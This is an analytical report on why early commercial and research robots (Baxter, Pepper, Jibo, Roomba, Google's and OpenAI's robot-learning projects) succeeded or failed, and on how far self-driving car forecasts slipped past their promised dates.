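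Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two of Rethink's Baxter robots in 2015 to load and unload its machine tools, but the robots missed their target positions and staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting. Crowe (2018) interviewed a dozen of Rethink's former distributors and integrators (firms that install robots in factories) for *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown*. One of them, Numatic Engineering, sold no Rethink robots in its first 12 months.

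Quick retraining also mattered less to customers than Rethink had hoped. Paul Maeder, an early investor who sat on its board, told ASME that manufacturers rarely move their production lines and so cared little about how fast they could retrain a robot. Brooks had seen this risk in 2012, when he said in a talk that Baxter was a poor choice for precise work and that he did not know whether customers could be persuaded to value quick retraining instead. In Xconomy's *Baxter Meets World* (2014), he defended Baxter's speed by pointing out that a slower robot could work longer shifts.

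Universal Robots, a Danish company, sold to the same small and medium-sized factories in the same years. Its arm was also safe enough to use near people, but it had stiff joints and stopped when its sensors detected a bump. It sold far better than Rethink's robots, even though its price started at close to $50,000 and Rethink's second robot, the one-armed Sawyer, cost about $26,000. Rethink had just passed 1,000 sales in September 2015, many of them to universities, while Universal Robots had sold more than 8,000 arms by the end of that year and reached 25,000 in September 2018. Numatic switched to selling Universal Robots' arms and sold one in the first week.

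Universal Robots' arm was at least as general as Baxter, so a narrow task cannot explain this result. The company sold a bare arm and let customers add whatever gripper or camera they needed. The arm's advantage over Baxter was its precision. Once installed, though, such an arm usually repeats one job in a space prepared for it, so a general machine can succeed if each customer needs it for only one job.

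Rethink had raised $149.5 million by the time it closed on 3 October 2018. It closed because a Chinese company that had been about to buy it withdrew, fearing that the US government would block the sale on national security grounds. Rethink needed a buyer because it was short of cash, largely because its robots were not precise enough to sell.

Germany's HAHN Group bought Rethink's patents and software. A related company, United Robotics Group, relaunched the brand in the United States in September 2024, but the new Rethink closed the following year. *Rethink Robotics shuts down — again* (Demaitre, 2025) quotes its last chief executive as saying that the new products were not ready and that the group's investors had withdrawn their money. The relaunched company sold robots made by a different start-up, so its closure is not evidence about Baxter's design.

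Baxter was popular with researchers. The roboticist Stefanie Tellex told Crowe that everyone in the field either had one or had a friend who did. Like Willow Garage's PR2, Baxter lasted longest with customers who wanted a robot to study.

### Pepper

SoftBank bought the French company Aldebaran in 2012 for $100 million, according to Demaitre (2025), *Aldebaran, maker of Pepper and Nao robots, put in receivership*. Aldebaran already made Nao, a small walking robot that universities used. It designed Pepper, a chest-high humanoid on wheels with a tablet on its front, for SoftBank. SoftBank (2014) announced in June 2014 that Pepper could read emotions and would go on sale in Japan in February 2015 for 198,000 yen, then a little under $2,000.

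SoftBank (2015) reported that the first 1,000 Peppers went on sale on 20 June 2015 and sold out in one minute. SoftBank had promised to launch in February, which gave it nearly nine months, counting to the end of that month. The launch took twelve and a half months, a slip ratio of 1.4. That week the Chinese retailer Alibaba and the manufacturer Foxconn each agreed to pay 14.5 billion yen for 20 percent of SoftBank's robotics business, which valued it at 72.5 billion yen. In SoftBank's announcement, its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said it would aim to be "the No.1 robotics company". Nestlé, which had ordered 20 Peppers to sell coffee, wanted them in 1,000 outlets by the end of the year, according to The Next Web (2015).

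The low purchase price was misleading, because a household that also paid the monthly fee of 14,800 yen would have spent about 730,000 yen over three years. According to The Robot Report, businesses paid 55,000 yen a month on a three-year contract, or 1.98 million yen in total.

For that money Pepper greeted customers, made simple conversation, sang, and showed information on its tablet. It could gesture with its arms but did no useful manipulation. Morten Paulsen, a stock market analyst, thought an iPad could do nearly everything Pepper did. Hyuga and Alpeyev (2021) add in *SoftBank shelves its robot Pepper, touted as the first machine with emotions* that when Pepper first appeared, people often asked whether it could vacuum.

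The end of Pepper's three-year contracts was a good test of whether outside customers would keep using the robot. According to Whitton, a Nikkei survey in October 2018 found that 23 of 27 companies did not plan to renew. The sample is small, but if these companies were even roughly typical, most of Pepper's business customers had lost interest once the novelty wore off.

SoftBank stopped making Pepper in August 2020 as unsold robots piled up. It did not publish sales figures, and the available counts disagree. Nussey's *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production* cites a source who put production at 27,000. Aldebaran's farewell video gave 17,000, according to Robophilosophy's *The Aldebaran Story Comes to an End*, and SoraNews24's *Goodbye Pepper, SoftBank to immediately pause production of iconic robot* (2021) reported 21,000 sold. Even the lowest figure meets the 2015 plan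 to build thousands a year. But that plan was about supply, and SoftBank created some of the early demand itself by putting Peppers in its own phone shops.

Pepper's failure had both organisational and technical causes. Managers in Tokyo clashed with the engineers in Paris, who complained about unwieldy software. Several people told Reuters that the conflict hurt the robot's development and that Pepper often broke down. Better relations might have produced a more reliable greeter with smoother software, but nobody could build a robot able to stock shelves or clear tables at Pepper's price.

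SoftBank's next robot, Whiz, allows a useful comparison with Pepper under the same owner. Launched in 2018, Whiz only cleans floors for businesses. Sales staff struggled at first to persuade customers to pay $500 a month for it, since it broke down and could clean only open spaces. Yet a SoftBank executive told Reuters in July 2021 that Whiz had received 8,000 orders in one quarter, when the pandemic had made cleaning a priority. Pepper's sales at that time were sometimes below 100 a month, according to Nussey in *SoftBank's robotics ambitions short circuit as Pepper loses power*.

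In the same article, Kazutaka Hasumi, the robotics unit's marketing chief, said, "We will still be selling Pepper in five years." SoftBank was still advertising Pepper on its website when the five years ended in July 2026. His forecast was correct in the sense that SoftBank still offered Pepper to customers, but probably wrong if he meant new robots, because Pepper had sold out in 2024, according to Aldebaran's video.

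By then Aldebaran had closed. United Robotics Group bought it in 2022 and stopped funding it in 2024, after Aldebaran lost about $29 million in a year. A court ordered its liquidation in June 2025, and 106 people lost their jobs. Eurofound's *Aldebaran, Bankruptcy in France* (2025) records that a Chinese company, Maxvision, paid 900,000 euros for Aldebaran's equipment and materials at auction. Maxvision also acquired the rights to both robots and set up a French company, Maxtronics, to continue developing Nao. Aldebaran had sold about 20,000 Nao robots, mainly to universities and research institutes.

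### Jibo, Kuri and Anki's toys

Three American companies tried to sell small, friendly robots to households. None of the robots had hands that could do chores.

Jibo was a tabletop robot that turned to face people, recognised them, took photographs and answered questions. Its makers began taking orders in July 2014 for delivery in late 2015 but did not ship it until autumn 2017, so the first buyers waited about 2.3 times as long as promised. By then Jibo cost $899, and Amazon and Google were selling voice-controlled speakers that could also answer questions, at a small fraction of that price. The company sold its assets in 2018, and customers later learned that the servers their robots depended on would shut down.

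Kuri, priced at about $800, drove around the house recording short videos and communicated mostly in beeps. Its maker, Mayfield Robotics, belonged to the German engineering group Bosch, which decided in 2018 that Kuri did not fit any of its businesses. Mayfield stopped production, refunded customers' deposits and closed. Whitton attributes this closure and Jibo's to high cost, lack of a clear market and competition from smart speakers.

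Anki had far more customers. Its toy robots Cozmo and Vector cost about $180 and $250, and the company had sold around 1.5 million robots by 2018. A toy only has to be entertaining, so Anki's robots did what buyers expected. The company still closed in spring 2019, when a funding round collapsed at a late stage. It had spent heavily on research to move from toys to more capable household robots, and toy sales alone could not pay for that work.

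Jibo and Kuri avoided manipulation, as Kiva's robots did. Kiva's robots could still do a valuable job without it, but Jibo and Kuri offered little that a speaker or a phone did not already provide.

### iRobot's bankruptcy

iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, launched in 2002, is the strongest case for selling a robot that does one thing. Pransky (2015), in *The Pransky interview*, put the company's sales at more than 12 million home robots, and the total later passed 50 million. No other household robot had sold so well for so long.

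iRobot's revenue then fell from about $1.56 billion in 2021 to $890 million in 2023. Chinese rivals such as Roborock and Ecovacs were selling vacuum cleaners that mapped rooms with lasers and mopped the floor, often for less money, and iRobot was slow to match them.

Amazon agreed to buy iRobot in August 2022 for about $1.7 billion. The European Commission objected that Amazon could make it harder for makers of competing vacuum cleaners to sell through its online store. The companies abandoned the deal in January 2024, and Amazon paid a termination fee of $94 million. iRobot announced it would cut about a third of its staff.

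iRobot's decline began before the deal collapsed, and most of the fall in revenue came while the purchase was still pending. The collapse cost iRobot a wealthy buyer, and the 17 months of waiting had left it with a $200 million loan that it struggled to repay. In December 2025 it filed for bankruptcy protection and agreed to transfer ownership to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its robots and had bought its debt.

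iRobot lost its market to companies that made robot vacuum cleaners better or more cheaply, so its bankruptcy was a failure of the company, not of the product. A narrow task can make a robot easier to build and therefore easier to copy.

### Does a narrow task explain success?

| Robot | Task | Environment | Units | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiva and its successors | Carrying shelves | Marked warehouse floor closed to people | Most of Amazon's fleet of over 1 million | In use and growing |
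| Roomba | Vacuuming | Floors in homes | Over 50 million sold | Still on sale; maker bankrupt in 2025 |
| Universal Robots' arms | Usually one repeated job per customer | Prepared factory workstations | 25,000 sold by September 2018 | Market leader in 2018 |
| Baxter and Sawyer | Light factory work with frequent retraining | Factories and laboratories | Just over 1,000 sold by September 2015 | Maker closed in 2018 |
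| Pepper | Greeting and company | Shops, banks and homes | 17,000 to 27,000 made | Production stopped in 2020 |
| Cozmo and Vector | Entertainment | Tables in homes | About 1.5 million sold | Maker closed in 2019 |
| Jibo | Company and simple assistance | Homes | Not published | Maker sold its assets in 2018 |
| Kuri | Company and home video | Homes | Not published | Production stopped in 2018 |

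The robots with a single practical job, Kiva's and the Roomba, stayed in use, while the four sold as helpers (Pepper, Jibo, Kuri, and Baxter with Sawyer counted as one) did not last as commercial products. Six cases are weak evidence. If two of the six were bound to succeed and the task made no difference, those two would be the single-job robots by chance one time in 15.

The evidence is even weaker because these cases are not a random sample. Kiva and the Roomba are famous because they succeeded, and Pepper and Baxter because they attracted so much publicity before they failed. The sample leaves out single-purpose robots that failed with little publicity and flexible robots that sold steadily to a few customers.

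Hindsight can also affect the labels. If Pepper had sold well, people might now describe it as a receptionist, which is a narrow job. Labeling each robot by the wording of its launch announcement guards against this. Rethink advertised "broad task flexibility" in 2012, and SoftBank called Pepper a "personal robot" in 2014, so both robots count as helpers.

A robot can have only one job and still need to manipulate difficult objects, although narrowness is also easy to confuse with avoiding manipulation. A laundry-folding machine, for example, has to handle soft, tangled clothes. The Tokyo company Seven Dreamers spent years developing Laundroid, a cabinet that folded clothes and put them in piles. Laundroid needed several minutes for each shirt, and the company went bankrupt in April 2019 without putting it on general sale.

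## Robot learning at Google and OpenAI, 2015–2023

The best-selling robots of the 2010s mostly avoided manipulation. From about 2015, researchers at Google and OpenAI worked on getting robots to learn it. Programmers of conventional robot arms write rules for finding an object and planning a path to it. The researchers instead trained neural networks, called learned policies, to turn camera images into movements. OpenAI gave up robotics in 2020, and Alphabet closed its robot-learning company, Everyday Robots, in early 2023.

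### The arm farm

Google's first large experiment was a room of robot arms, nicknamed the arm farm, that practised picking objects out of bins. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) reports more than 800,000 attempts recorded in two months, using between 6 and 14 arms at a time. People only changed the objects and switched the system on.

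The arms began with random movements, which succeeded 10 to 30 percent of the time. To judge each attempt, the robot checked whether its fingers had stopped short of closing, then dropped whatever it held and compared pictures of the bin before and after the drop. The researchers used these results to train a network to estimate, from a camera image, the chance that a proposed movement would end in a successful grasp. To choose a movement, the software scored 64 candidates, kept the best six, generated 64 more like those, and stopped after three rounds. It chose a new movement two to five times a second, so the arm could follow an object that rolled away.

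In 100 attempts on objects not in the training data, the arm failed 20 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a hand-programmed system. The comparison is a little unfair, because the hand-programmed system's depth camera was about a metre from the table and could not detect small, flat objects. Many practical systems put the camera on the robot's wrist instead.

Training on more data reduced the network's failures at emptying a bin. It failed 47.5 percent of the time with the first eighth of the data, 36.7 percent with a quarter, 25 percent with half, and 17.5 percent with all of it. Each doubling removed a little over a quarter of the failures on average, but some of this gain came from the better quality of the later attempts.

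Levine and colleagues warned that the method was unlikely to work with a very different robot, or on shelves, because the robots had practiced only on flat surfaces. Shelves are still difficult, even for Amazon's Vulcan arm.

### QT-Opt

Two years later, Google had a method that needed less data and worked better. For *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) collected 580,000 grasps with seven arms over four months, in about 800 hours of robot time. After a further 28,000 grasps, the arms succeeded in 96 percent of attempts on new objects, compared with 78 percent for the 2016 method on the same test. If each doubling of data had kept removing failures at the 2016 rate, the older method would have needed roughly 30 million grasps to reach 96 percent. A forecaster who assumed that only the amount of data would change would have been much too pessimistic.

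The gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions lead to success later. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the arm finished holding an object and 0 if it did not, minus a small penalty for each step. The network learned a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. For every recorded step, training moved Q(s, a) towards

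r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for that step, s′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The number γ is slightly below 1, so early success counts for more than late success. Repeating this update passes value back from a successful grasp to the earlier movements that made it possible. The 2016 network had only judged whether a movement followed by closing the gripper would work. The QT-Opt arms learned to prepare a grasp, for instance by pushing blocks apart or knocking over a ketchup bottle that was easier to hold on its side.

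The final 28,000 grasps were unusually valuable. With the stored data alone, the success rate was 87 percent. The extra grasps came from the current version of the policy, so they probably exposed the mistakes it was still making.

The 96 percent figure comes from a test in which the arm put each object back in the bin, so easy objects kept reappearing. When it had to empty a bin of 28 objects, it succeeded in 76 percent of 30 attempts, only slightly better than the older method's 72 percent. The last few objects, which a warehouse customer would also want picked, were usually small and often stuck in a corner.

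### Sorting office waste

Google next moved from fixed arms to one-armed wheeled robots built by Everyday Robots. In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) trained them to sort rubbish in offices, where people often put things in the wrong bin. The robots had to find each misplaced item and move it to the correct bin for recycling, compost or landfill.

A robot that starts with no skill almost never sorts an item correctly by chance, and so it earns no rewards to learn from. The researchers dealt with this in stages:

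1. They wrote a simple grasping program that worked about 20 percent of the time, and ran it both on real robots and in simulation. A second network altered the simulated pictures to look more like photographs.
2. They set 15 tasks of increasing difficulty, from picking up anything at all to sorting. Success at the easy tasks produced the first successes at the hard ones.
3. They put 20 robots in a "classroom" of 20 waste stations, where the robots practised continuously. Each week or so, the team retrained the policy on all the data so far and sent the new version to the robots.
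4. They trained a separate vision network to mark each misplaced item with a coloured dot showing which bin it belonged in.

The arm farm had checked its results automatically, but in this project people had to label every attempt as a success or failure from the images.

The project lasted 24 months and used 9,527 hours of robot experience. Most of this experience came from the classroom, which produced 540,000 attempts in four months. The 23 robots serving 30 waste stations in three working office buildings added only 32,500 attempts, partly because the pandemic had emptied the offices.

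In tests on nine difficult arrangements of rubbish, the robots correctly sorted 84 percent of the misplaced items. A policy trained only in simulation sorted 67 percent, and one without the coloured dots 59 percent. Moving to a new place made almost no difference, with a success rate of 93 percent on matching scenes in both the classroom and the offices.

The rubbish that office workers actually threw away was harder to sort. In one period during the pandemic, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53 percent, but over only 15 visits to waste stations. Once people returned to the offices, the reduction was 39 percent over 277 visits. The robots then encountered overflowing bins, spilled liquids and packaging too big for the gripper. A person would still have had to deal with most of the misplaced waste.

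### SayCan and RT-1

Google's researchers wanted a robot to do many jobs, not just sort waste, so they combined learned skills with a large language model, a system trained on text that can suggest how to carry out a request. Such a model may suggest something the robot cannot do, such as using a vacuum cleaner on a spilled drink when there isn't one available.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a method that limits a robot's choice of next step to a list of skills it has learned. For each skill, SayCan multiplies two estimated probabilities: the language model's estimate that the skill is a useful next step, and an estimate, learned by reinforcement, that the skill would succeed from where the robot is now. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.4. If no sponge is in view, the chances of success might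 be 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.36, so the robot looks for a sponge. It then repeats the calculation for the next step.

The robots learned their skills mostly by imitation. Over 11 months, people wearing virtual-reality headsets guided ten robots through 68,000 demonstrations. The robots also made 276,000 attempts on their own, but only 12,000 succeeded and were worth imitating.

The researchers tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen where the robots had trained, it chose a correct plan 84 percent of the time and carried out the whole instruction 74 percent of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent. Planning was only slightly worse there, so most of the loss came from handling objects. The gap between planning and execution was clearest with drawers, where the system planned all 21 requests correctly but completed only 33 percent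 of them. Even these results depended on the robot having the objects' locations in advance and using hand-written software to drive to them and put them down.

Later in 2022, *RT-1* replaced separate skills with a single network. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) collected about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months, covering 744 instructions such as "place water bottle upright". The network was a transformer, the same general design as a language model. Three times a second, it took the instruction and the six most recent camera images and chose one of 256 values for each part of the robot's next movement. It was trained to predict what the human operator had done.

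RT-1 carried out familiar instructions 97 percent of the time and 21 new ones 76 percent of the time. The new instructions recombined known parts, so a robot asked for the first time to pick up an apple had already handled apples and picked up other things. In a new kitchen or on an unfamiliar counter surface, the success rate fell to 59 percent. Earlier network designs trained on the same data did much worse on all three measures.

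A robot that succeeds at each step 97 percent of the time would complete a ten-step job only about 74 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰), assuming that steps fail independently and the robot cannot recover from a failure. At 76 percent per step, it would complete the job about 6 percent of the time.

### What the data cost

| Study | Robots | Time | Training data | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm farm (2016) | 6–14 | 2 months | 800,000 grasps | 80% on new objects |
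| QT-Opt (2018) | 7 | 4 months | 608,000 grasps | 96% on new objects; 76% when emptying a bin |
| SayCan (2022) | 10 | 11 months | 68,000 demonstrations and 12,000 successful attempts | 74% in a mock kitchen; 60% in a real one |
| RT-1 (2022) | 13 | 17 months | 130,000 demonstrations | 97% on familiar instructions; 76% on new ones; 59% with new backgrounds |
| Waste sorting (2023) | 23 | 24 months | 9,527 hours | 84% of items in tests; 39% less misplaced waste in busy offices |

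Robots could practise grasping unattended and check their own results, so each arm in the arm farm produced between 29,000 and 67,000 attempts a month. Each RT-1 robot produced about 590 demonstrations a month, some 50 to 110 times fewer. A demonstration is worth more than a random grasp, but it needs a person. Unsupervised attempts had been a poor alternative for SayCan's robots, because only 4 percent were successes worth keeping.

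A company like Alphabet could afford the operators' wages. If every RT-1 robot had needed one full-time operator, the demonstrations would have taken about 18 person-years of work. At an assumed $60,000 a year, that is $1.1 million, or $8.50 per demonstration, not counting the robots or the engineers.

Collecting demonstrations becomes expensive when a robot must follow many different instructions. RT-1 had about 175 demonstrations for each instruction. At that ratio, a helper that could follow 100,000 instructions would need 17.5 million demonstrations, costing about $150 million. The success on new instructions suggests that the ratio would fall as the network reused what it had learned, but the poor results in new kitchens suggest that the data would also have to come from many more places. Developers of language models had no comparable problem, since people had already written the text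 and put it online.

### Everyday Robots

These robots belonged to a project that began in January 2016, when Hans Peter Brøndmo joined X to work out what to do with the staff and technology left over from Google's 2013 purchases. In his 2024 Wired essay, *Inside Google’s 7-Year Mission to Give AI a Robot Body*, he describes the aim as fully autonomous robots that would help people with a growing list of everyday tasks. He and his colleagues thought ageing populations and labour shortages would create demand. They expected the work to take a long time and very likely cost billions of dollars.

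Brøndmo's public forecasts were cautious. In 2017 he wrote that final answers could be decades away, and he judged that robots had not yet reached the stage of the Apple II, an early home computer.

By November 2021 the project had more than 100 prototypes working in Google's offices, and it left X to become a separate company within Alphabet. Brøndmo (2021) reported in *Everyday Robots Are (Slowly) Leaving the Lab* that a robot built to sort rubbish could also wipe cafeteria tables with a squeegee, open doors and straighten chairs. Morris (2023) added in *Alphabet’s layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria* that the fleet helped keep conference rooms tidy during the pandemic.

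Brøndmo's main evidence of progress was that robots were learning faster. In 2016, robots had needed the equivalent of four months' practice by one robot to learn a simple grasp with 75 percent success. In 2021, a robot learned to open doors with 90 percent success in less than a day of real practice. The improvement is real but smaller than it looks, because the 2021 robot had first practised in simulation and its engineers had five more years of experience.

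His one near-term prediction, made in 2021, was that staff at Google's headquarters might see the robots wiping tables and checking meeting rooms in the coming months, and that the robots would spread to more buildings and tasks over time. The waste-sorting robots were indeed working in three office buildings in 2022. He gave no date for robots that would help older people at home, and said such uses were far ahead. He broke no promise comparable to Andy Rubin's of a "suite of 1.0 products" before 2020. But Google was both maker and customer, so the robots never reached a paid trial with an outside company, let alone sustained outside use.

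On 20 January 2023, fourteen months after the announcement, Alphabet said it would lay off about 12,000 people. *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs* (Wessling, 2023) reports that Everyday Robots, which had more than 200 employees, was one of the few projects the company closed entirely. X's own history, *Everyday Robots*, calls the closure a graduation to Google, because some of the technology went to Google's other robotics researchers.

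Alphabet had a financial reason to make cuts. Its profit had fallen 21 percent in 2022 to $60 billion, and its speculative businesses, which included Everyday Robots and the self-driving car company Waymo, had lost about $6.1 billion. But Alphabet could have afforded to keep Everyday Robots going, since it was probably a small part of that loss. At an assumed $300,000 per employee, its payroll would have been about $60 million a year, or 1 percent of the loss.

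Two people who worked on the project have given different accounts of what it lacked. Brøndmo blames impatience. Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024) quotes him as saying that building such complex systems "went way beyond" what venture-funded start-ups had had the patience for, and that he feared the United States was wasting its lead. Yet his own backer, one of the richest companies in the world, closed the project after seven years. A former employee, speaking anonymously at the time, denied that the closure reflected a lack of progress and thought that with the right focus a meaningful product was possible within five years. The employee thought the company had never settled whether it was doing research or making something to sell.

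Both have reasons to defend the work, but the published results support their claims of progress. The same results make a quick product look unlikely. A robot that handled 39 percent of the misplaced waste in a busy office, or followed 59 percent of simple instructions against a new background, needed much more than a better business plan. The employee's five-year forecast runs until February 2028, but nobody can fairly score it because its condition, "the right focus", was never met. Results elsewhere are not encouraging. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* finds that in 2026 most tasks that require robots to handle objects remain largely in the laboratory, except for simple jobs in controlled settings, such as warehouse picking.

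The closure was therefore an organisational decision about a technology that was improving but still years from being useful to customers. The 2022 results are better evidence of the rate of progress than the closure is.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI tried to avoid the time and expense of collecting data on real robots by using simulation. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, faster than real time, and nothing breaks. But no simulator reproduces friction, weight or lighting exactly, and a policy that relies on the simulator's errors fails on a real machine.

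In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used simulation to train a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. They changed the friction, the appearance of the objects and many other properties between simulated attempts. A policy that works in all these versions has a good chance of working in reality, which is in effect one more version. The hand learned without human demonstrations but still picked up techniques that people use, such as letting gravity help turn the block. When sensors tracked the block, the real hand made a median of 13 successful turns in a row, compared with zero after training without the random variation.

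In October 2019 the same approach produced a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated how the simulation varied. Training began with a single version of the simulation, and the software widened the range of conditions whenever the policy did well, for example by allowing larger and smaller cubes. Training totaled about 13,000 simulated years.

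A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy had to turn them without dropping the cube. OpenAI announced success rates of 60 percent for scrambles that took 15 turns to undo and 20 percent for the hardest scrambles, which took 26. These rates come from only ten attempts, and two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 percent. If every turn were equally risky, the reported rates would imply that the hand completed each one 94 to 97 percent of the time. That is close to RT-1's score on familiar instructions, and as with RT-1, longer tasks failed more often.

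OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led the team, explained in a podcast interview the following July that OpenAI could make enormous progress wherever it had plenty of data, but robotics did not have enough. He had believed that robots could progress very far using data they generated themselves, but by 2021 he thought that first training a model on large amounts of existing data was a far more efficient way to make it capable.

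His explanation is consistent with the team's 13,000 years of simulated practice, because all of it involved one hand and one cube. Engineers had to build the simulation for that task and would have had to build another for laundry or cooking. Text from the internet covers an enormous range of subjects without such work, and OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model trained on it, a few months before the robotics team closed.

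Zaremba also said that he still believed in the team's approach and that a company devoted to robotics would have continued. OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence, and language looked like a faster way to get there. The shortage of data was a technical obstacle, but the decision to stop depended on what else the researchers could work on, so it was not a forecast that robot learning would fail. OpenAI later started a second robotics team.

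### Toyota's patient laboratory

Toyota was a more patient owner. In November 2015 it committed $1 billion over five years to the new Toyota Research Institute, which had no deadline for launching a robot. Gill Pratt, who had just finished running the DARPA Robotics Challenge, led the institute. It worked on safer cars, robots to help older people at home, and new materials, so robotics received only part of the money.

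The Toyota Research Institute outlasted both OpenAI's first robotics team and Everyday Robots. In 2023 its researchers, with colleagues at Columbia University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published Diffusion Policy, a method for training robots from demonstrations. The policy starts with a random sequence of movements and refines it in steps until it resembles what a person would have done. That September the institute reported that it had used the method to teach robots more than 60 skills, including pouring liquids and using tools.

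Toyota kept a team together long enough to benefit from better methods, but after nearly eight years the team had not produced a household robot that anyone could buy. Toyota had never promised one by then, but this is still evidence against the idea that Everyday Robots lacked only time and a tolerant owner. With a few more years of funding, Everyday Robots would probably have produced better research results but not a product.

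### What outlived the closures

Many of the researchers stayed in robotics. Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn, Karol Hausman and Brian Ichter, who had all worked on SayCan and RT-1, helped found Physical Intelligence in 2024 to build general models for robots. Eric Jang, who had worked on QT-Opt and SayCan, left Google in 2022 for the humanoid robot company now called 1X. Some of OpenAI's team moved to language models instead, including Bob McGrew and Jerry Tworek, who had both worked on the Rubik's Cube hand and later held leading positions in language model research. These moves helped OpenAI but took experienced people out of robotics.

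Data from older robots also helped newer ones. When Brohan and colleagues added 209,000 successful grasps from the QT-Opt arms to RT-1's training data, an Everyday Robots machine's success rate at picking objects from a bin rose from 22 to 39 percent, although the two robots looked and moved differently. With training on the QT-Opt grasps alone, its success rate was zero. The improvement encouraged researchers to pool their data, and by late 2023 a group had combined 60 datasets covering 22 types of robot, as *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023) describes.

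The machines also stayed in use. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), Google used an Everyday Robots machine for both RT-1 and its successor, RT-2. RT-2 is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. It learned from web data as well as robot data, which partly addressed the data shortage Zaremba had described. In March 2025 Google announced Gemini Robotics, which brought the knowledge of Google's main language model to robots, according to Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* (2025).

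## Self-driving cars: promised and actual dates

Alphabet closed Everyday Robots in 2023 but kept funding Waymo, its self-driving car company, which now runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. A driverless car is embodied AI built for a single task, driving. Companies have invested more in driverless cars than in any general-purpose robot, and their executives have repeatedly predicted when the cars would be ready.

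### Eight promises

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, made the first promise in the table when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars (Mountain View Voice, 2012). Chris Urmson, who ran Google's car project, made the second when he indicated to reporters that people might be able to buy a self-driving car in about four years (Fortune, 2015). Ford said it would have a fully autonomous car by 2021, with no steering wheel or pedals (Durbin, 2016).

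Where a company named only a year, the deadline is the last day of that year. Ratios for events that have not happened yet are calculated as of early December 2026.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012 | People could "count on one hand the number of years" until they experienced the technology | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | 1.6 |
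| Google, October 2015 | A car to buy in about four years; "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license" | Google has never sold one | At least 2.8 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in commercial service in 2021 | Ford gave up in 2022 | At least 1.9 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | People still drive most Lyft rides | At least 2.0 |
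| General Motors, November 2017 | Commercial launch "at scale" in dense cities in 2019 | Its Cruise unit first charged for driverless rides in June 2022 and closed while still small | 2.2 for the first paid rides; at least 4.3 for "at scale" |
| Uber, January 2018 | Self-driving cars in real service, not a test, within 18 months | Uber customers in Phoenix could get a driverless car from October 2023, but it was Waymo's | 3.8 |
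| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production, starting in 2020 | 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 | At least 1.8 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | A handful of cars from June 2025, with staff on board | At least 4.5 |

All eight promises missed their dates, and the median slip ratio is at least 2.1, using the lower figure for General Motors. But people remember these promises because they were bold. Fortune noted in 2015 that most car executives thought a commercial self-driving car was a decade or more away. That forecast was too pessimistic about taxis, which reached Phoenix in five years, but it was correct about cars for private buyers and more accurate than any promise in the table.

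Uber's and Tesla's high ratios partly reflect their short deadlines. Uber was a little over four years late, compared with three for Brin.

Five of the eight promises were about scale. A paid driverless service was running in Phoenix in 2020, before the deadlines that Ford and Lyft had set, but both companies broke their promises because they had forecast large fleets. The executives misjudged how quickly the technology would spread more than they misjudged when it would first work.

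### Uber, Argo AI, Cruise and Apple

Uber started its self-driving unit in Pittsburgh in 2015, largely by hiring about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon University. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The employee at the wheel was watching a video on her phone. By December 2020, Uber had reportedly spent about $2.5 billion on the unit. That month, with Uber under pressure to become profitable and the pandemic reducing demand for rides, it handed the unit to another developer, Aurora, and invested $400 million in that company.

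Ford promised $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI in 2017, and Volkswagen later added cash and assets worth $2.6 billion. Argo failed to attract new investors, and its two backers shut it down in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off", and Ford turned to driver-assistance systems that it could sell sooner.

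Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, got much further. Brooks credits it with the first regular driverless service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. It cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

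Apple worked on a car from 2014 to February 2024 and reportedly also spent more than $10 billion. It never announced the car, so there is no promised date to compare with the outcome. The project's leaders kept changing, and so did its goal, from a car without a steering wheel to an ordinary electric car with driver assistance. Google's robotics division also had trouble with changing goals.

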